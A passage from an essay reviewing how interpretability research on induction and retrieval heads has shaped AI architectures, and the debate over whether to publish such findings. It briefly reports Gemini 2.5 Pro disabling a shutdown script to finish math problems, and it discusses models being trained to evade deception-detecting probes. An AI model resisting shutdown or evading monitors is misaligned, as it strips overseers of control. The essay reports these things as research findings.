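We can't estimate a success rate from these eight cases, because the report includes only cases that someone had already linked to interpretability. It leaves out unpublished failures and any successes that companies kept private.

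### What designers took from the findings

Designers have used the findings as tests, as components and as measurements.

The H3, Mamba and Kimi Delta Attention papers all use associative recall, the induction head task, or both as tests. These tests can be run on any architecture and don't require looking inside a trained model.

Shifted keys, n-gram heads and short convolutions are components that developers build into a model before training, and the trained model then runs without further intervention. A function vector is also a component, but someone has to insert it each time the model runs.

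Retrieval scores and Attention Tracker's readings are measurements that show which heads to protect, strengthen or watch, so the user needs access to the model's internals and usually has to change the software that runs it. RetMask uses retrieval scores only during training, so it doesn't require changes to that software.

The widely used methods make all their changes to the model before anyone runs it. Methods that intervene while the model is running have not been widely adopted.

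### MiniMax's search for cheaper attention

MiniMax, a large Chinese AI developer, has said that it examined induction and retrieval heads while choosing a design. It released its M2 model with full attention in all 62 layers, although an earlier model had been a hybrid. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes alternatives in which the team gave part of the model sliding-window attention, where each token reads only a fixed number of recent tokens, and continued training for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. The results were fine on short texts but poor on long ones.

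| Score before fine-tuning | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| In-context learning (from HELMET) | 75.8 | 72.7 |
| Retrieving several items, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Retrieving several items, 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| Finding the most common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translation learned from the prompt | 44.8 | 27.2 |

In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Sun, MiniMax's head of pretraining, offered the explanation that retrieval and induction heads had formed early in pretraining and later training could hardly change them. The team could have looked for these heads and left them on full attention, but Sun thought it "nearly impossible to discover them all from human priors". The research on heads helped MiniMax understand the failure but didn't give it a solution. The team rejected the windows because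 of the scores.

*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) did on a small scale what Sun thought impractical. The researchers disabled each of the 512 attention heads in Llama 3.2 1B in turn, kept the 20 that mattered most for looking up values by key, and converted the other 492 into state space layers. In the resulting model, 11 of the 20 attention heads were critical for that task, compared with 5 of the 492 converted heads.

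M2 has 2,976 heads and uses up to ten times as many parameters per token, so the same search might take around 50 times as much computation, which a company could afford. Choosing what to test is harder, because disabling heads identifies only those that matter for the chosen task, and people use M2 for thousands of tasks.

Developers can also use measurements of retrieval heads to guide a design without finding them all. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) tracked the two strongest retrieval heads in each of several hybrids during training. These heads began learning much earlier when the sliding windows were small. The proposed reason is that a large window already covers most of the useful connections between tokens, leaving the full-attention layers little to learn from. A developer training a hybrid from the start could therefore choose smaller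 windows. This may not help in MiniMax's situation, where the heads had formed before the windows were added.

### Training already finds the mechanisms

Uptake may be limited partly because transformers form induction heads whether or not anyone has described them. If a developer builds in something the model would have learned anyway, the only gain is a shorter training time. This fits the findings that data meant to teach copying did not improve pretraining, and that the lead from Baichuan's KV shifting shrank as training continued. It also fits prompting, since models already give more attention to clear examples than to ambiguous ones.

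Recurrent and convolutional models are an exception because ordinary training did not give them reliable recall, and a description of the induction circuit helped H3's designers find a better layer. Canon layers are another exception because they improved transformers that could already look back at the previous token, and the improvement remained after a trillion tokens of training.

This also doesn't explain the memory savings. Training rewards a model for predicting text, not for saving memory, so it doesn't teach the model to stop storing distant tokens for heads that never use them. Someone has to identify those heads, or at least train gates to find them. The explanation best accounts for the lack of large gains in ability among ordinary transformers.

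### The bitter lesson

A broader argument is that hand-built structure loses its advantage as computing power grows. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) wrote that general methods that use computation had been the most effective by a large margin over 70 years of AI research. Researchers tend to assume that the computation available to them is fixed, in which case building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. But computation keeps getting cheaper, so in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more of it becomes available for general methods to use.

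Sutton also argued that researchers should build in only methods that can discover structure, and stop building in simple ideas about things like space, objects and symmetry.

A circuit that a person has described and wired into a model looks like the kind of human knowledge Sutton warned against building in. Several results are consistent with his warning. A hybrid with a few layers of full attention beat designs meant to imitate attention's recall. In cache compression, learned memory allocations did better than sorting attention heads into two classes. KV shifting had a smaller lead in Baichuan's larger model than in its smaller one, though the two models also differed in learning rate and length of training.

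Short convolutions have remained in use, perhaps because they build in little structure and leave their function to be learned in training. Baichuan's trained model, for instance, kept the shifting operation but used it mostly for something other than induction. Hybrid models have remained in use because they free computation and memory for longer texts, a reason consistent with Sutton's argument.

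In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) rejects the premise that ideas from interpretability must be highly customized. He gives the example of position encoding, where researchers studied how transformers represented position, found the limits of the early method, and developed others that helped make long contexts possible. Making models larger would not have fixed the early method. Potts also credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better state space models, naming H3 and Based.

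The position example shows that analysis can lead to a general method, but Potts counts it as interpretability only "in a broad sense", and it didn't require explaining what particular attention heads do. H3 is a better example of a circuit's influence, though by itself it never displaced attention.

Research on attention sinks may be the best support for Potts's view. These sinks are the first few tokens, on which many heads place a lot of weight, apparently because attention weights must add up to 1 even when there is nothing useful to read. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) cites this research in explaining a learned bias that lets tokens attend to almost nothing. The developers found that hybrids with sliding windows matched or even beat full attention with this bias, although they say the theory remains unsettled. Because the bias is learned and applies to heads in general, nobody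 has to identify special heads. But MiniMax tried adding sink tokens and still had poor results on long texts, so a sink alone doesn't solve the problem in every model.

### Cheaper methods that ignore internals

Many problems that interpretability could address have a simpler remedy. Marks's *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* proposes, as a rule of thumb, that interpretability is unlikely to beat the best ordinary machine learning when a behavior is easy to produce and detect, because a developer can collect examples of the behavior and train against it. Marks names resistance to jailbreaks as one such case, and the best results against many-shot attacks did come from fine-tuning and from adding a refusal to the prompt.

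Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to a similar view after years of work on more ambitious methods. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team recommends that researchers start with prompting, simple steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop more complex methods only when those fail.

In one of the team's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The researchers found confusion in its reasoning about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

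The team had also spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features that people can try to interpret. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, said they were good at suggesting unexpected explanations but did worse than simpler techniques when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. Those techniques included adding vectors to activations, so the simplest method that works can still require access to the model's internals.

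The same reasoning explains much of the record on prompts and task vectors. A developer can try an extra example in minutes, and prompt caching saves most of the money that a vector would. The computation needed to test heads one at a time grows in proportion to their number, as *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) notes. If that was the main obstacle, the faster methods for function vectors should lead to more use, but it is too early to tell.

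Cache compression is different because a cache can't be shrunk from outside the model, but even there, methods that don't account for what each head does remain competitive. The gates that protect against injected instructions are a stronger exception, since they did far better than a fine-tuning defense. However, Marks would probably not count them as interpretability, because his definition requires that humans understand the model's computation, and the gates work without that understanding.

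### Partial accounts

Some methods may have done poorly because the accounts behind them leave out too much. In the study of a transformer's communication map, Wang disabled the five strongest induction heads in each model. This removed between 3.6 and 63.7 percent of the improvement the models normally get from seeing random text a second time. Deleting a subspace that many components share removed far more. A short list of induction heads can therefore leave out much of the mechanism that performs induction.

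The label also leaves out much of what the heads do. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online debate among researchers, one participant estimated that replacing induction heads with code that copies strictly by the induction rule might recover 10 to 20 percent of the performance lost by disabling the heads. A reply cited experiments that gave about the same range. The rest would come from things the heads do that the rule doesn't cover.

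More careful study doesn't guarantee a final answer, either. Barez and colleagues describe small networks that learned group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team published an explanation of the learned algorithm in 2023. Another argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one, and a third showed in 2025 that both explanations were incomplete.

Current models are also harder to study than the ones in which researchers made most of these discoveries. M2 has 256 small networks, called experts, in each feed-forward layer and uses eight of them for each token. As Barez and colleagues point out, changing an activation in such a model can also change which experts later layers select. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the activation from that of the different experts.

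Methods that depend on a particular list of heads or a single vector suffer most when the mechanistic account is incomplete. Task vectors failed on tasks with several parts, and DuoAttention's list of heads came from a test of exact copying that didn't cover everything users need. MiniMax worried about much the same problem when it considered protecting individual heads.

Errors in the theory have mattered much less for recall tests. The H3 and Mamba teams relied on the claim that induction heads explain most in-context learning, which later research narrowed considerably. Their tests still detected a real weakness in recurrent models, though the early versions were too easy.

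### Access to running models

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues list the need for open weights and for expertise in the methods among the barriers to practical use. Both clearly matter for task vectors, attention steering and re-weighting.

Limited access to models can't explain the limited uptake of results on training data or architecture, because the people who train a model have complete access to it. Companies with closed models could also offer task vectors as a service. They already sell prompt caching, which requires changes to the same software.

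Missing software may be as much a result of low demand as a cause of it. Sun listed features that efficient attention still lacked in 2025, including reliable storage of its state at low precision and support for caching shared prompts. Moonshot and others nevertheless built large hybrids and the software to serve them, because the savings were worth the effort. MiniMax also changed course, and in May 2026 it was preparing M3, a model with sparse attention, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*. *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) describes a diagram from the company that showed generation running 15.6 times as fast with a million tokens of context. No one has shown a comparable saving from using task vectors instead of cached prompts in a typical service.

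### Undisclosed use

Developers might be using these findings without saying so. Companies with closed models publish little about how they build them, and some of those companies have large interpretability teams.

Even a company that releases its weights may mention such work only by chance. MiniMax accidentally left its sliding-window code in M2's public release, and people asked why the finished model didn't use it. Sun's remarks about induction and retrieval heads come from an addendum written to answer that question. The later technical report mentions the analysis of heads in a few words, in a list of things the team tried.

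Orgad and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that when researchers cite interpretability papers, they usually don't credit those papers with any change to training, architecture or evaluation. This is evidence of limited influence within published research, but it doesn't rule out influence that developers never wrote down.

Some evidence counts against heavy undisclosed use of the public findings. Moonshot, AI21 and Yandex have described their architectures in detail and mostly justify them with benchmark scores, recall tests and cost. MiMo's developers openly cited research on attention sinks. All these companies could read the papers on induction heads and had good reason to try anything that promised a large advantage. If the findings offered one, at least one company would probably have found it and said so. This argument is weaker for discoveries that a closed laboratory never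 published.

The evidence that could show whether a developer used the research depends on what the developer took from it. A component leaves traces in a model's code and weights, so anyone can check an open model for shifted keys or for heads with different cache sizes. Only documents or statements from staff could reveal that a company used recall tests or measurements of heads, because these leave no trace in the code or weights.

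Independent trials would also help to show whether developers don't mention a method because it isn't very useful or because they keep its use secret. If a method produced a large gain in a big model over a well-tuned baseline and no major developer mentioned it, undisclosed use would be plausible, because developers would have a strong reason to adopt it. If careful trials find little or no gain, as they did for copying data, low usefulness is enough to explain the silence. Short convolutions are the most likely candidate for undisclosed use in closed models, since large public trials found a real benefit and some open models already include them.

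An unexplained lead in long-context recall would be weak evidence by itself, because better data or more computation could also produce it. The best evidence would be a company's dated records, if they showed that a particular finding prompted a change and included a comparison of otherwise identical models with and without that change. A company could release such records once the model was obsolete, when they would no longer help competitors much.

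## The dispute over publishing interpretability findings

Many AI safety researchers hope that interpretability will help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. But interpretability could also help others build more capable systems, so some of these researchers have argued for keeping certain findings private. H3 became their main example because its designers credited Anthropic's work on induction heads.

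### From a theoretical worry to a real case

H3 appeared in December 2022, a year after Anthropic first described induction heads. Lawrence Chan, a safety researcher, later recalled that H3 had alarmed people on Twitter. This led to a discussion with Marius Hobbhahn, and the two wrote a forum post in 2023 on whether to publish mechanistic interpretability at all. (A different Chan led the study of bursty training data.)

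Later that year, Magdalena Wache wrote a post about H3, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*. Wache had thought the worry was mostly theoretical until H3 provided a real example. Wache didn't expect H3 or Hyena to speed up AI much or become the leading design, but saw them as evidence that people who understand a system better will also make it more capable. Wache suggested learning from military research, where scientists share results with one another but not with the public, but also called publishing a great driver of scientific progress and remained undecided.

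### Three positions on publication

Hobbhahn and Chan saw good reasons to publish by default. Alignment is probably hard enough to need many people, who can build on one another's work only if they can read it. Publication also attracts newcomers and criticism. The risk is that a finding can directly improve a model, give someone else an idea for an improvement, or become a tool that speeds up ordinary development. So far they knew only of cases where a finding had given others an idea. In two cases, researchers had confirmed that the induction-head work was a core motivation for their capability papers.

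They concluded that the decision to publish should depend on how easily a finding advances alignment compared with capabilities. A risky result might go only to a few trusted people at first, and a safer one to a forum read mostly by alignment researchers or to an academic conference. They considered foundational insights the riskiest, because these can change how people design and train models. They saw less risk in methods for detecting something inside a model, and hardly any in one more example of a known kind of circuit. They advised caution by default because nobody can take back a publication.

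Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that interpretability researchers should keep private any insight that could significantly advance the most capable systems. He agreed that the field was not yet close to such insights and that secrecy would slow its growth. But he thought that if researchers ever understood models well enough to make powerful AI safe, they would probably have learned how to improve it along the way. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (Mckernon and Shovelain, 2023) quotes his prediction that a successful field would start "stumbling across serious capabilities improvements before it saves us".

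Soares therefore wanted a network of researchers from different organizations who would share results freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. A contributor to Hobbhahn and Chan's post added that researchers should build such arrangements early, because they might not have time to do so later. Soares also thought it much more important to stop publishing direct capabilities research.

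Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought that barriers to sharing would do more harm than publication. Nanda's reasoning was that alignment probably depends on getting good at interpretability, the field is still bad at it, and the best way to improve is to build a large academic community, which can't grow if its members hide their work. Such a community would also attract people from capabilities research, which Nanda counted as a gain. Another participant pointed out that interpretability tools, like other software, improve when thousands of people use and correct them, and would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could then inspect their own models.

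Nanda cared more about which projects people choose than about what they publish, reasoning that if a result would be harmful to publish, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. Nanda also suggested asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without improving anyone's understanding of models, and gave induction heads as an example of a concerning direct effect.

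### Two arguments from the replies to Wache

One commenter in *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* argued that exploratory research, even when it could help capabilities and alignment equally, will probably help capabilities first, because more people work on capabilities and the problems are easier. As evidence, the commenter said that every paper using interpretability to advance capabilities seemed to rely on Anthropic's general study of transformers, while narrower research on what models value had produced a way to steer them by adding vectors to their activations. The commenter recommended more research on models' values.

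Another participant objected that capabilities might be easier than alignment because many methods work, in which case one more adds little. A single workable method for alignment could be worth far more. This participant also doubted that narrow research would help with problems nobody had noticed yet.

Chan replied to Wache that researchers had credited interpretability with advances before, but that none Chan knew of had improved state-of-the-art models or lasted as models grew. Chan saw this as an instance of the bitter lesson. On this view, H3 should hardly change anyone's mind.

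Chan also gave the best objection to this argument. If lasting advances are rare, we learn little from each failure, and a single success could matter a great deal. Suppose each finding has a 2 percent chance of producing an advance that saves AI developers a year. Then 20 findings in a row have a 67 percent chance of producing nothing, even though each one brings more capable AI forward by about a week on average. Someone who looked only at the 20 failures would estimate no effect. Rare findings could also matter a great deal for alignment, so this objection doesn't by itself favor secrecy.

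### How easily findings transfer

Chan revised this view in March 2024, after reading the paper on Mamba. Mamba had matched transformers trained with the same computing power and needed much less computation to run. Chan and Nanda had argued that such advances were extremely unlikely to improve frontier models, and Chan wrote that this argument "feels substantially weaker". But Chan still doubted that interpretability deserved much of the credit. Researchers had studied models on toy tasks long before, and Mamba's designers hadn't used the measurements from Olsson and colleagues' paper.

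Newer models weaken the 2023 argument further. Some much larger models, including Kimi K3 and Inkling, still use designs connected to induction-head research, though in both cases the connection is loose and the developers had other reasons for their choices.

The ideas that transferred, such as recall tests and the look-back at the previous token, were simple. Function vectors and lists of retrieval heads have spread much less, partly because people have to extract them again for each model. So a finding's scientific depth is a poor predictor of how easily others can use it.

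### Who uses a finding first

Induction heads fit the commenter's prediction that capabilities research would benefit first, because H3 came out about two years before Attention Tracker, the earliest of the defenses based on attention heads. But since then, research on attention heads has helped defenders more than attackers.

Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability, wants to use it for both purposes. In *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* (February 2026), the company announced that it had raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation. It also reported halving one language model's hallucinations, or made-up statements, with training guided by interpretability.

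Goodfire's chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, explained the broader plan in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. For example, a model trained on many math solutions written in the voice of a pirate would get better at math but also learn to talk like a pirate. Goodfire breaks each change to the model into labeled parts, so that a developer could keep the math and discard the pirate voice. Simply deleting the pirate part doesn't work, because the model finds another way to learn it, but McGrath says other algorithms can work. He expects the approach to help models learn from fewer examples and to give people more control over the models' values, which would advance both capabilities and alignment.

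Training of this kind also carries a risk unrelated to the speed of progress. Hobbhahn and Chan had warned that if researchers published their tools for detecting deception, developers might train models against them until the tools no longer worked. McGrath takes this problem seriously and suggests using some interpretability methods in training and keeping others for testing.

Goodfire's work on hallucinations provides some early evidence. The company trained a model using rewards from a probe, a small classifier that reads activations. The probe ran on a frozen copy of the model, which made it harder for the model being trained to learn to evade the probe. After training, the probe could still detect the model's hallucinations. This is encouraging, but hallucination differs from deliberate deception.

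In a forum exchange in *TheManxLoiner's Shortform*, McGrath said that using such methods to train a frontier model would first require a strong solution to the testing problem. McGrath also thought it "highly unlikely" that leading AI companies would be among Goodfire's main customers, because they would have strong reasons to build the technology themselves. A critic replied that one of them would more likely buy Goodfire.

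Nine months later, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. OpenAI's leaders had spoken with Goodfire while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's own AI had caused security breaches, which suggests that safety was at least part of the reason. But a frontier developer that owned Goodfire could use its methods for any purpose.

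OpenAI has also hired Goodfire as an outside evaluator. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) lists it among four organizations that will examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company, under terms that cover publication and disclosure. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of evaluators but said they would get less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, had promised. These contracts also restrict sharing, but they are agreements with a developer, unlike the network that Soares proposed.

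Open research has helped with safety as well. In September 2026 the research institute Ai2 described how Goodfire used Ai2's fully open system for the later stages of training. Goodfire traced unwanted behavior to individual training examples and tested fixes that preserved the model's broader improvements. Outsiders couldn't do this if a company kept its training data private.

### Whether the same designs would have come anyway

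Publishing a finding does little harm if others would soon have built the same thing without it. There is good evidence that they would have for some of the designs people trace to induction heads, since short convolutions and tests of associative recall both existed before Anthropic described these heads.

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 critique, makes a similar point about the discovery itself. Researchers detected the sudden jump in copying ability by tracking a model's loss and having it copy random tokens. According to the critique, interpretability added only the finding that induction heads appeared at the same time. That understates interpretability's contribution to H3, whose designers drew on an account of how the heads work. But someone could have reached a similar layer by trial and error, so the account probably only led to the design sooner,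 and nobody knows by how much.

If Anthropic had kept the finding private, another group would probably have made it before long, because induction heads are common and easy to detect. Restrictions on publishing are more likely to work for findings that few people outside the leading companies can reproduce because the research requires unusual access or very expensive experiments.

### Whether the field is still far from dangerous

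In 2023 Soares and Nanda agreed that interpretability was not yet good enough to do much for capabilities. Researchers now disagree about how much has changed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata of Goodfire argued for the working hypothesis that researchers can understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that others were unconvinced. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of what happens inside the best models. Potts called the essay little more than a hunch. The two sides may disagree partly because they mean different things by "understanding", since a person can know what a neuron responds to without knowing how the network uses it.

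If Cammarata is right, the field may be nearing the point where Soares thought researchers should stop publishing some of their results. Goodfire published the essay online. Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during the talks with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

Faster progress in AI has also strengthened the case against secrecy. Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, has argued that AI is well ahead of interpretability and advancing very quickly, so researchers must move fast for their methods to mature in time. If he is right, keeping findings secret would help only if it delayed capabilities more than it delayed interpretability. That seems unlikely for most findings, because capabilities research has many other sources of ideas.

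### How risky in-context learning research is

Accounts of in-context learning have probably been riskier to publish than most other mechanistic interpretability findings, though the harm so far appears small. Mckernon and Shovelain proposed rules for judging which research is safer. They considered it safer to study a model's values than its plans, and safer to make models understandable to people than to other AI systems. They also expected detailed studies of one unusual network to be safer than general insights. Their example of a safe study was Nanda's analysis of a small network that had learned modular arithmetic, addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock.

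Induction heads do poorly by these rules. They occur in nearly all transformers, provide an ability that every developer wants, and suggested a simple test for new designs, while understanding them reveals little about a model's values. The record in 2023 supported this assessment, since the two capability papers that Hobbhahn and Chan knew of had both drawn on work on induction heads. But that may reflect the close attention people were paying to induction heads, and no one has systematically counted what the rest of interpretability has contributed.

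Other ways of studying models may have helped developers more. Mckernon and Shovelain's example of an insight that directly improved capabilities was DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, which worked out how large a model should be for a given amount of computing power without examining the model's internals. A reply to Chan's note on Mamba described attention sinks as more directly helpful than induction heads, especially for making models faster.

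The risk also varies among findings about in-context learning. The basic idea of an induction head has been public since 2021, so another paper about one gives designers little new information. Findings about function vectors and task vectors look safer still, because these vectors have rarely beaten ordinary demonstrations and no known product uses them. Findings deserve the most caution when they reveal an ability that current designs lack and suggest an easy way to add it. H3's designers had such a finding for state space models.

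Goodfire's training methods could soon pose a greater risk than any of this work. They rely on probes and labeled parts of a model's activations, and the company's plan doesn't depend on induction heads. If these methods let frontier models learn much more from each example, publishing them could speed up AI progress far more than H3 did. They might also do more for alignment than any account of in-context learning has, so whether to keep them private would still depend on who could use them first.
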